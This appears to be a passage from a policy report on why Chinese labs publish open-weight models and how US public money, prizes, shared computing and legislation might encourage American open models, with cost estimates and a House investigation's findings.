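| Zhipu | GLM-4.5, July 2025 | Three state-backed rounds in early 2025; government bodies held 4.9% when it listed in January 2026 |

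DeepSeek fits the state explanation worst. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for the lab from his own hedge fund and holds 81.6% of its Chinese company. The national fund's small stake is reportedly the only outside stake with voting rights, so it could matter for future releases, but it can't explain R1. DeepSeek also has other sources of money. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that in October the lab was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent, a private technology company.

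Moonshot looks entirely private on its share register because the state holds its 18.1% through funds and partnerships. The largest part, 7.4%, belongs to the national pension fund, which may care only about its return. WireScreen's figures describe a single day in August 2026 and don't show when the stakes were bought, so some could be older than Kimi K2. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes a researcher who said that state investors also bring computing power and data. He mentioned technological self-sufficiency as a strategic aim, for example through Chinese chips. Both open and closed Chinese models can serve that aim.

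The case that state support led to open releases is strongest for Zhipu. The company grew out of Tsinghua, a public university, and The Manila Times (2025) reported that it raised three state-backed funding rounds within weeks of each other, including 300 million yuan ($41.5 million) from the city of Chengdu. Zhipu released GLM-4.5 a few months later. But it had already published a small open model, ChatGLM-6B, in March 2023, so the 2025 funding did not start its open releases.

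### The case in the House report

Two Republican-led committees of the US House of Representatives, the Select Committee on China and the Homeland Security Committee, think the state matters much more. Their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published on 20 November, concludes that open-weight distribution is a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent.

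The committees cite a directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The directive was probably part of the AI Plus policy. The committees also cite researchers at a state academy, who described an approach that combines cheap technology exports with ties that customers find hard to break. They say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses while charging prices that American developers struggle to match.

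This was an adversarial investigation. Its subtitle accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to Chinese models, and the chairmen compare those models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. They name three companies as sources of documents and briefings, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. These companies can explain why Americans use Chinese models, but they have no special knowledge of why Chinese companies publish them. The academy researchers' description may be accurate, but it doesn't show that a company published a model because an official told it to.

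The Chinese start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax lost more than $10 for every dollar they earned, according to China Innovation Watch (2026). But American start-ups also lose money, so losses alone aren't evidence of a state strategy. In *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026), Rhodium Group found that Chinese AI companies rely heavily on selling shares and on bank loans. Rhodium expects that if the state invested more aggressively, the money would still go mainly to chips and not to the labs.

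The state's share of the money is probably larger than its direct stakes suggest, though nobody has measured it well. Many Chinese banks are state-owned, so some of the loans may be a form of public support. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* also reports that state investors have led some of the largest funding rounds in AI.

### Support that closed models get too

The conditions attached to public money affect a company's decision to publish more than the amount does. In the formula for when publishing pays, S includes only the subsidy a company gets for publishing, not money it would get anyway.

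Most of the Chinese support that Luong describes would help a closed lab just as much. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, although data centres in those regions were using only 20–30% of their capacity. The government also pays part of customers' bills for using models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, adds that companies can get vouchers for computing power, data and model services. This support makes models easier to train, so there are more that companies could publish, but it gives them no reason to choose open weights over closed ones.

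Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have also funded open-source AI specifically, which is closer to a subsidy for publishing. Luong puts this funding in the millions. Moonshot alone raised more than $3.9 billion in the first five months of 2026, so local grants are unlikely to have determined whether it published its weights.

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, also warns against treating a low Chinese price as proof of a subsidy. Good engineering or a decision to give up profit for market share can produce the same price, and outsiders can't easily tell the three causes apart.

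### Why publishing suited the companies

Chinese developers had less to lose by publishing model weights than American ones. According to China Innovation Watch, DeepSeek set off a price war in 2024 that cut the price of access to models in China by 92%. Luong also notes that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software. M, the margin a company loses by publishing, was therefore small in China.

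Chinese law can require companies to help the state's intelligence services, so a foreign bank has good reason not to send its data to a service in China. If the bank runs downloaded weights on its own machines, its data never reaches the developer. The model could still contain censorship or security flaws, but the bank can test for some of these. Open weights thus gave Chinese companies access to foreign customers who would have refused a closed Chinese service. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen in customer service.

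These users don't necessarily pay the developer. Taboga reports that Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of only $300 million in June 2026, although it was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion. For a start-up, the more immediate reward may be investors' attention. Luong argues that a popular open model also helps a new company attract staff and customers. This is plausible, since many of China's leading AI researchers come from a few institutions and presumably know one another's work. But the evidence on recruitment is thin, and Luong's main example, MiniMax's successful share sale, is about investors.

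Cloud sales explain Alibaba's open releases well. Customers who choose Qwen can rent Alibaba's servers to run it, much as Google hopes to sell computing to people who use Gemma. Alibaba also owns part of Moonshot and MiniMax, so it can profit when these competitors do well. This motive doesn't apply to DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu, which have no large cloud business.

The shortage of chips gives start-ups another reason to publish. Within days of Kimi K3's release, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it couldn't serve all the people who wanted them. A lab in that position loses less by letting others host its model. In the illustrative example from the Anthropic section, a lab that sold 200 trillion tokens a year had a margin of $1.6 billion. With only enough chips for 20 trillion tokens, it would have a margin of

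20 million × ($10 − $2) = $160 million,

so it would have a tenth as much to lose. It could also respond to the shortage by raising its price, which would make publishing more costly again. This motive may weaken in any case, because Rhodium Group reports that supplies of both Chinese and Nvidia chips to Chinese companies have been rising.

Scarce chips also led Chinese labs to develop methods that need less computing power, and publishing these methods lets other labs use them. In testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computing and memory needed to process long texts and which Zhipu has adopted. This sharing benefits Chinese AI as a whole. But a single company would do even better by using everyone else's published work and keeping its own secret, so the common benefit doesn't explain why each company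 publishes.

Zhipu's business suits open weights unusually well. In the first half of 2025, it earned 85% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, at a margin of 59%. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* found that the company considers the public sector a significant source of revenue and has courted telecoms companies, most of them state-owned. These customers pay for a working installation, so a free download takes less business from Zhipu than from a company that sells tokens. Public purchasing probably did more than any other state support to make open releases affordable for Zhipu, although the state was paying for installations rather than for open releases.

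A further possibility is that Chinese models are cheap to give away because their developers copied part of them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude. Taboga doubts that copying is enough for long tasks. If an imitator has a probability ε of departing from its teacher's path at each step, its chance of departing at least once in T steps is

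1 − (1 − ε)^T.

A model trained to copy another model's answers that has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one over 100 steps. The answers it learned from may not include examples of recovering from the mistakes it makes, so a lab still has to do expensive reinforcement learning of its own. Copying could lower the cost of developing a model like Kimi K3, but it probably couldn't replace most of the work.

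### Did American export controls encourage openness?

Jin and colleagues propose that American restrictions made open models more attractive in China. A developer who might lose access to foreign chips or services has a reason to prefer models that run locally on whatever hardware is available. China's policy documents also link open source to self-reliance.

To test this, Jin and colleagues studied language-model repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub around major American policy events. They counted forks, which are copies developers make of a repository to use or change its code. Forks of repositories associated with China rose by an average of 0.143 per repository per week, or one extra fork every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 for repositories associated with the United States. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips. After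 the controls of October 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power.

The results show an association, but they don't establish that the controls caused the change. The comparison with American repositories removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally, but some events affected them differently. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and OpenAI did not offer it in China, so Chinese developers had an extra reason to turn to open models. Forks also measure how much people use open software, not why the management of Alibaba or DeepSeek decided to publish weights.

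The timing still fits this explanation better than the state funding explanation, at least for DeepSeek. The company trained V3 and R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier American export controls, and it published both models long before a state fund bought a stake in the company.

### What the markets made of R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga compared share prices over a few days around the releases of two strong Chinese open models, R1 (24–27 January 2025) and Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026). If open models mainly threatened American labs, shares in companies tied to those labs should have fallen most.

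The S&P 500 fell 1.5% after both R1 and Kimi K3, but different companies fell the most. After R1, Nvidia fell 17.0%, apparently because investors thought AI might need fewer chips than they had expected. After Kimi K3, Nvidia fell only 4.6%, while Zhipu fell 35.1% and MiniMax 17.1%. Alibaba, which has other businesses, fell 0.7%. Taboga concludes that the companies most at risk are those that sell near-frontier models and little else.

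These are simple price changes, and Taboga does not claim that the releases caused them. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Moonshot had promised Kimi K3's weights but had not yet published them, so investors were reacting to a new competitor as much as to the prospect of free weights.

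Taboga also checked whether Kimi K3 was as cheap as its list prices suggested. The table shows the cost of running all the tests in Artificial Analysis's index.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of all the tests | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
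| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

Kimi's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but running the tests on Kimi cost only 29% less. Compared with Fable, Kimi's tokens cost 70% less and the tests 57% less. The savings shrank mainly because Kimi wrote about 130 million tokens to complete the tests, roughly twice the median for other models. It was also the slowest model in the comparison.

Taboga's conclusion that Kimi K3 had no clear economic advantage seems a little too strong, because a saving of 29% to 57% is worth having when speed doesn't matter. Other hosts may also run the published weights faster than Moonshot could in July, when it was short of capacity. But Kimi K3 was not the nearly free substitute for American models that R1 had seemed to be. Its $15 price suggests that a Chinese company will charge more when its model is good enough to justify it.

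So far, the growth of open models has not reduced the use of closed ones. Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter tokens from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI's closed models fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. But weekly use of these models on OpenRouter rose from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion.

### Signs of a retreat from openness

Chinese companies have never published all of their models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu all have some closed models. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its trillion-parameter flagship of 2025.

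The House Homeland Security Committee says that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committee sees this as China starting to charge for the dependence it has created. But Amazon and Meta put similar conditions on Ergo and Muse Spark Open, and a company losing money would want large hosts to pay whether or not it was following a state plan.

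The need for revenue is growing. The 13 listed Chinese companies that Rhodium Group surveyed, which include cloud, telecoms and data-centre companies as well as labs, expect to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026. Revenue from AI labs covers less than 8% of that, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025, but negative 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. If investors provide less money, the labs will have a stronger reason to charge for their best models.

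The government may also become less supportive of open releases. The Straits Times reported that the Commerce Ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in June and early July 2026 about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones. Officials were still discussing the scope, and the limits might apply only to future models. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, but more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or within China.

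No such limit stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and President Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open-source development at a conference in 2026. But the talks suggest that official support depends on how valuable the models are. Open release suited China when its models were behind and needed users. Officials might be more inclined to withhold a model that could find security flaws in other countries' systems or in China's own.

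### What an American policy could copy

Public purchasing would be the easiest part to copy. American agencies could pay companies to install and maintain open-weight models on government machines, which would give start-ups such as Reflection the kind of customers that Zhipu has in China. The government could also offer cheap computing or vouchers. It could improve on most Chinese support by making the money conditional on publishing the weights.

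Paying labs to publish their weights would probably work best for companies in a similar position to the Chinese labs, such as Reflection and Arcee. They trail the leaders and earn little from selling access to their models, so a modest payment could cover most of what they would give up. Buying a small stake in a lab looks less promising. DeepSeek published its most famous model without a state shareholder, and the Chinese state's stakes in labs don't appear to oblige them to publish future models.

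An American government could not copy the conditions that let Chinese companies publish their model weights without giving up much business. Rhodium Group estimates that all Chinese AI models together had annual recurring revenue of about $10.7 billion, while Anthropic alone took in more than that in the second quarter of 2026. American labs can already sell closed services to many foreign customers who would not trust a Chinese provider. They also have more chips to serve those customers, and no sensible policy would create a chip shortage to make publishing more attractive.

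## Public money: the ATOM Project, the Ai2 grant and shared computing

The clearest American example of public money for open models is a five-year award to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit that makes the fully open Olmo models. The government also gives researchers access to shared computers. Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, wants a much larger effort in which several American labs, each with at least 10,000 advanced chips, train leading open models.

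### Why a government might pay

A published model helps many people who never pay its developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $100 million to train and saves 10,000 organisations $50,000 each, for a total benefit of $500 million. If the developer earns only $50 million from the model, it would lose $50 million by training it, so it doesn't. A subsidy of a little over $50 million would change that decision, and society would be $400 million better off after subtracting the training cost. Economists make the same argument for publicly funding basic research.

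If a free Chinese model already gives the same organisations $480 million of the $500 million benefit, the new model adds only $20 million and isn't worth its cost. The case for subsidising an American model therefore depends on what it would offer that Kimi and Qwen don't.

Trust is one such benefit. In April 2025 Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned Congress that developers can put backdoors into models and that nobody has a good way of detecting them. He thought the danger was small for chatbots but would grow as organisations let AI agents act for them (Fist, 2025, *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*). A subsidised American model could also be a fallback if Chinese companies stop publishing theirs.

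Research is the other main benefit. Lambert argued in *Towards American Truly Open Models* (Interconnects, August 2025) that closed labs spend most of their resources on the next model, while outside researchers work on ideas that may matter in two, five or ten years. Those researchers need models whose inner workings they can study. He noted that much of the work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, used Alibaba's Qwen.

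Fully open models can also save other labs from repeating experiments. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work rather than the final model. Closed labs keep the results of that work private, and companies that publish only weights withhold most of them. The estimate comes from Ai2's internal research, and not every failed experiment is useful to others. Foreign labs can also read whatever Ai2 publishes, which is good for science but weakens the argument that a subsidy would help America compete.

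### What the ATOM Project asks for

ATOM stands for American Truly Open Models. Lambert originally recommended "at least one lab" focused on open models with 10,000 or more leading chips, though he also wanted several centres so that one failure would not end the effort. The later recommendation, on The ATOM Project's website, is for "multiple labs".

Each lab would need fifty to a few hundred people. Lambert expected the largest models to have 200 to 600 billion parameters or more, and wanted smaller versions for phones and ordinary servers. Ideally, the labs would publish the training data, code and intermediate versions as well as the weights. He wanted results within 6 to 12 months.

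Lambert insists on concentrating the money. Ten labs with 1,000 chips each have as much computing in total as one lab with 10,000, but each would take ten times as long to train the same model, which could be out of date by the time it was finished. A government that followed his advice would have to refuse many good applicants.

The project is a campaign, and Lambert said he was not raising funds for an organisation of his own. He suggested that companies, philanthropists and government agencies could contribute. The signatories include well-known academics such as Percy Liang and Christopher Manning of Stanford, but also people whose employers could benefit, such as Ai2's chief executive at the time and a research director at Nvidia. Lambert also worked at Ai2 when he launched the project.

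The proposal has no budget, but a rough estimate is easy to make. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, renting 10,000 chips for a year costs

10,000 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $175 million.

At $5, the rate assumed earlier for Reflection's chips, it costs $438 million. Neither figure includes staff, data, storage, safety testing or serving the model to users. If we assume, for illustration, that 150 people cost $500,000 each, staffing adds $75 million and raises the lower estimate from $175 million to $250 million a year. Three such labs would cost $750 million a year.

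Ten thousand chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If 82% of those went to exploratory work, about 16 million would remain. The two main training runs for Reflection's Beam took about 10.3 million, so the remainder would be enough for about one and a half models like it. Beam ranked tenth among open models when it came out, so 10,000 chips would not guarantee a leading model.

The target also looks less ambitious than it did in 2025, when Lambert described Meta as competing alone against five Chinese labs. Since then, Reflection has used about 10,000 chips for part of Beam's training, and Nvidia, Meta and Amazon can use more. The best American open model still trails the best Chinese one, which supports Lambert's description of 10,000 chips as an "entry point".

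Lambert now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit that studies post-training, the stages that turn a model that only predicts text into a useful assistant or agent (Lambert, 2026, *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*). In slides for a November lecture, he warned that this work was quickly becoming too expensive for most outsiders, as pretraining had by early 2023. He thinks the problem is solvable with "a lot of funding and commitment" (Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*). An ATOM lab would therefore probably cost more now than when he proposed it.

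### What the Ai2 award has bought

On 14 August 2025, ten days after Lambert's text, Ai2 (2025) announced $75 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of America's basic research, and $77 million from Nvidia. The money supports a five-year project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). NSF described the project's goal as a fully open suite of advanced models for American scientists.

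The award comes to about $30 million a year, of which taxpayers provide $15 million. Ai2 also has to pay staff, but even if it spent the full $30 million on renting chips at $2 an hour, it could keep only about 1,700 running, a sixth of what Lambert wanted for one lab.

Ai2 announced on 7 May 2026 that its new computing cluster of Nvidia B300 systems was coming online. That was almost nine months after the award, and Lambert had hoped for finished frontier models in 6 to 12 months. Ai2 said the cluster's purpose was to use computing well and share the results, not to compete on size.

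The research published so far fits that purpose:

- Molmo 2 can follow objects through a video. Its version with 8 billion parameters beat the original 72-billion Molmo on key benchmarks, and Ai2 released nine new datasets with it.
- MolmoPoint improves a model's ability to point at things in an image.
- Olmo Hybrid has a mixed design similar to that of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. In some cases it needed about half as much training data as earlier models to do equally well.

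None of these is an American rival to Kimi. Before the cluster opened, the ATOM Project called Olmo 3 32B Think, from late 2025, the best fully open reasoning model. But few models are fully open, because most developers don't publish their training data.

Scientists can do research with Olmo that they can't do with Kimi or gpt-oss. Yuan He, then at Oxford, led a study of why a model may accept a fact stated one way and reject it stated another way. The explanation involved how often names appear in the training data, which researchers can count only if they have the data. In late November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with copies saved throughout training. Researchers can resume training from one of these copies with a different recipe and see the effect. Such models wouldn't win customers from Anthropic, but they are cheap to make,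 and hardly any company has a reason to make them.

### Ai2 loses its leaders

Ai2's other funding became less certain in 2026. Its main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created from the estate of Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who started the institute. According to people who spoke to GeekWire, the fund is replacing general annual support with grants for specific proposals, and is likely to favor practical uses of AI over open foundation models. A spokesperson said Ai2's mission was unchanged and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

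Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, left in March and joined Microsoft's superintelligence team. Hanna Hajishirzi, who helped lead Olmo and the NSF project, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Molmo, did the same. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that the cost of "extreme-scale open model research" was "extraordinary" and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of philanthropic money.

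The NSF award continued after these departures, which is a good argument for funding projects over several years. But it could not keep the people who left. Microsoft could offer them far more computing, and a programme that spends $30 million a year in total will often lose staff to companies like it. Hilf said Ai2 would continue with Olmo and that all its programmes for 2026 had funding.

A November grant from Google is one example of what other donors will support. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Google would give Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting the climate up to 50 years ahead. Ai2 will publish the training code. The tool could be very useful, but it would not reduce the shortage of strong American open language models.

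### The AI Action Plan and shared computing

The Trump administration endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. According to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, the section on open models has two main recommendations. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency would hold meetings to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use open models, and academics and start-ups would get more access to computing, data and software through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The plan lets each developer decide whether to publish its models and offers no payment for publishing them.

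Nvidia's Jack Wells presented the Ai2 award as aligned with the plan (Wells, in *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*). But the plan can't have been the reason Ai2 applied. NSF normally numbers proposals by the fiscal year in which it receives them, and this one's number starts with 24, so Ai2 probably applied by September 2024, when Biden was president.

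The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the administration had moved "from strategy to execution". The progress he reported included a request for information on rules that hold back AI, faster construction of data centres, and the Genesis Mission, which combines federal datasets and supercomputers to speed up science (Lima-Strong, 2026, in *Transcript*). The Genesis Mission may produce useful scientific models, but it isn't a programme for general open-weight ones. In their open letter of July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and others were still asking the government to provide computing for start-ups and researchers.

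NAIRR began as a pilot at the NSF in January 2024. Agencies and companies contribute computing, data, software and models, and researchers apply to use them. In 2023, a federal task force estimated that a full-scale version would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

This arrangement suits a student who wants to fine-tune a small model or test a large one, but it is badly suited to training a leading one. If NAIRR divided 5,000 chips equally among 500 projects (both numbers are invented), each project would get ten. One project would then need about 37 years to repeat Beam's pretraining, which took 3.2 million chip-hours. Lambert considers NAIRR important, but insufficient for this reason. A larger budget would help him only if NAIRR also gave a few teams thousands of chips each, leaving fewer for many smaller projects.

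NAIRR could also make existing open models easier to use. Fist proposed that it host American open models, subsidising their use by researchers, start-ups and small firms. He thought large organisations might stay with the first open model they adopted because approving new software takes so long. Hosting a model would cost far less than training one, but the money would go mostly to inference, and the developer might get nothing unless NAIRR also paid a fee.

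Congress has considered making NAIRR permanent. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who chairs the House research subcommittee, said in January that his CREATE AI Act would write it into law. In June he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a much broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), with one section on NAIRR and another on federal "grand challenges" in AI. Any bill that this Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse. A permanent NAIRR would still need money from Congress every year.

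### Prizes and purchase commitments

Fist also proposed federal prizes for open models. The government would pay only if a developer met the goal and published the result, so taxpayers would not fund failed attempts. Congress has already authorised agencies to run prize competitions, and the research agencies overseen by the House science committee offered more than $60 million in prizes in 2024.

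That would not go far in paying for large models. Arcee spent about $20 million on its Trinity family. A company with a one-in-three chance of winning would need a prize of

$20 million / (1/3) = $60 million

just to break even on average, which is about as much as those agencies offered for everything in 2024. It would also need the $20 million up front. A prize moves the risk of failure from taxpayers to developers, which suits Nvidia much better than a start-up or a university.

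Prizes work better for narrower goals. Fist's example is the Vesuvius Challenge, a private competition with a $700,000 grand prize that produced an open AI model for reading carbonised Roman scrolls. He suggested prizes for open models in drug discovery, materials science and genomics, and for methods of finding backdoors or reducing misuse. Judges can test for some of these, and many small teams can afford to compete. But there is no obvious test for a generally useful model, and developers can tune their models to whatever benchmark the judges choose.

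With a purchase commitment, the government promises in advance to buy from whoever meets its standards. Donors promised vaccine manufacturers $1.5 billion in this way to get pneumonia vaccines to poor countries. For open models, agencies might promise to spend $100 million on installing and supporting an American model with published weights. A start-up such as Reflection could show that promise to investors, which is worth much more than a memorandum without a price. The risk is that agencies commit to a model worse than the closed ones their staff would otherwise use. A tax credit would help these start-ups less unless the government paid it out in cash, since they probably have no profits to tax.

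### New developers or existing labs

All these programmes mainly help developers train new models. The government could instead pay a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic to publish a model it already has. A new open developer needs money for training but gives up little revenue by publishing, whereas an established lab has already paid for training and would want compensation for lost sales.

Buying a year-old flagship could cost the government less than funding an ATOM lab, but the model would be well behind ones that anyone can already download. In the illustrative example from the Anthropic section, publishing a year-old model cost the lab $97.5 million a year, compared with $250 million for an ATOM lab. A year-old flagship would be about 12 months behind the closed frontier, much further than Amazon's Ergo or Kimi K3.1 Pro. To improve on Ergo, the government would have to buy a flagship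 less than about six months old. Improving on Kimi would take one less than about three months old, which might still be the lab's best-selling product. The price would then be much closer to the $1.6 billion a year that the lab in the example lost by publishing its flagship.

Payments to existing labs would also reward companies such as Nvidia and Meta for publishing weights, which they already do. If the government started paying for releases, these companies would have a good reason to wait for an offer before publishing the next one. Limiting payments to companies that have never published would avoid some of this waste, but it would penalize those that had published without being paid.

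Funding new developers doesn't guarantee a strong model, as Reflection's experience shows. But a government that pays for training can require the developer to publish its data and methods, which an established lab would probably refuse to sell at any realistic price. Funding new developers is therefore better for scientific research, though paying an established lab would be a more reliable and far more expensive way to get a model better than Kimi quickly.

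### How the sums compare

| Item | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|
| NSF's share of the Ai2 award | $15 million |
| The whole Ai2 award | $30 million |
| One ATOM lab, chips only, at $2 an hour | $175 million |
| Reflection's payments to SpaceX | $1.8 billion |
| Anthropic's computing, at the rate of mid-2026 | $22 billion |

Anthropic spends as much on computing in two and a half days as Ai2 will get from the award over five years. An ATOM lab's chips would cost about as much each year as Anthropic spends on computing in three days. Anthropic spends much of that money on serving customers, which a research lab could leave to others, so the gap in training budgets is smaller. It would still be very large, and public money on this scale can't put a lab ahead of the closed labs.

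Hilf's doubts about the cost therefore apply to taxpayers as well as philanthropists. Open models also date quickly, as Meta found with Spark Open, and a subsidised one could be obsolete before the government finished auditing it. Waste is a serious risk for a programme that promises to beat Kimi, but less so for Olmicro, because scientists can learn from a small model for years after better ones appear. Scientists still use Pythia, a similar set of models from 2023.

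Public money can also bring political control. NSF funds Ai2 through a cooperative agreement, which under American law means the agency expects to be more involved than with an ordinary grant. A future administration could press a lab to change how its model talks about politics, or cut its funding. At the January hearing, Haley Stevens, a Democrat, complained that the 2026 budget cut $325 million from the federal standards agency, NIST, which also works on AI. Long agreements and more than one funder offer some protection. Publishing the training data also helps, because outsiders can look for political changes. But private donors change their priorities too, as Ai2 found with the Allen foundation.

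Safety becomes a harder problem if the programme succeeds. While models like Olmicro add almost nothing to what criminals can already download, a subsidised model stronger than Kimi could add a great deal, and nobody could withdraw it. Lambert wants funders to give labs money "with the directive to release the models openly", but a lab whose next grant depends on publishing has a reason to play down a bad test result. The funder could remove that incentive by paying in full even if independent testers decide that a model is too dangerous to publish.

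The government shouldn't assume that general AI laws will take care of this. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a typical 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would need

10²⁶ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days, to reach the limit. An ATOM lab with H100s that trained several models a year would stay below it. The draft's definition of a frontier developer also covers only those with more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. Safety tests would therefore have to be a condition of the funding.

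Private investment has grown so much since 2025 that public money might now replace some of it. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors valued Arcee at more than $1 billion in September 2026. A grant to Arcee or Reflection could only save their investors money. A subsidised lab would also compete with both companies for chips and staff, and its free models could take some of their customers. Public money is much less likely to displace private money if it pays for work that companies have little reason to fund, such as independent safety tests and copies of a model saved throughout training.

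## Congress and the White House: promoting American models and restricting Chinese ones

Grants and shared computing make open models cheaper to train. Congress and the White House have also considered measures that cost taxpayers less, such as publicising American open models and keeping Chinese ones out of government work. These measures only give American companies a reason to publish weights if customers who leave Chinese models switch to American open ones, and many could instead buy access to a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Some federal security decisions have also made publishing a strong model riskier.

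### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

A House subcommittee on commerce passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152) on 1 September 2026. According to its Republican sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), the Commerce Department would have to:

- identify what stops people from adopting American open models, and develop policies to help those models compete;
- work with American companies, including start-ups, to increase adoption;
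- assess the risks of foreign adversaries' models, including threats to data, censorship, weak safeguards and help with weapons;
- publish its findings, and compare those models with American open ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance.

None of these duties involves paying a developer, so S, the subsidy for publishing, would stay at zero. A company could still gain if the department removed a real obstacle or if a favorable official comparison brought it customers. That might help a little-known start-up such as Arcee, but it would make almost no difference to Anthropic, which would lose far more by publishing Claude's weights than it could gain from publicity.

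Such a comparison could even hurt American developers. If the department had published one in November, readers would have learned that Kimi K3.1 Pro was better than any American open model. Some might have switched to Kimi, and others to a closed American service.

In Evans's summary, a "qualified open model" is one that US persons develop and make available. France's Mistral would therefore get no help, although France is not an adversary. Models from covered nations, or from entities those nations control, are also excluded. Derivatives are harder to classify. An American company that fine-tunes Qwen and publishes the result has developed the derivative, but Alibaba developed most of what is in it. Counting such models would let a company qualify without training a large model of its own, but excluding them would require the department to trace which models each one was built from, which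 is often difficult.

### What the House investigators found

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published an investigation that details why American companies use Chinese models. Over seven months the committees collected documents and written answers from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, received classified briefings, and held closed meetings with agencies, companies and academics.

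The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). They chose companies that used Chinese models, so the cases show how such use works but not how common it is. The chairmen also had firm views before they saw the evidence. When they announced the inquiry in April, they wrote that Airbnb's and Anysphere's choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026).

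Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb and DoorDash have not paid any Chinese developer. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

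DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000, so the total could have been as low as $125,000. The company said it might need six months to replace one model inside a larger system but could switch most other uses almost immediately.

Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

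The chairmen's comparison with Huawei, whose telecoms equipment Congress paid $5 billion to remove, fits Anysphere's case in one respect, because a company can put a Chinese model inside its own product without customers noticing. But DoorDash's answers suggest that replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing a phone network. If Beijing blocks access to later models, a company can also keep using the weights it already has, although they will gradually fall behind newer models.

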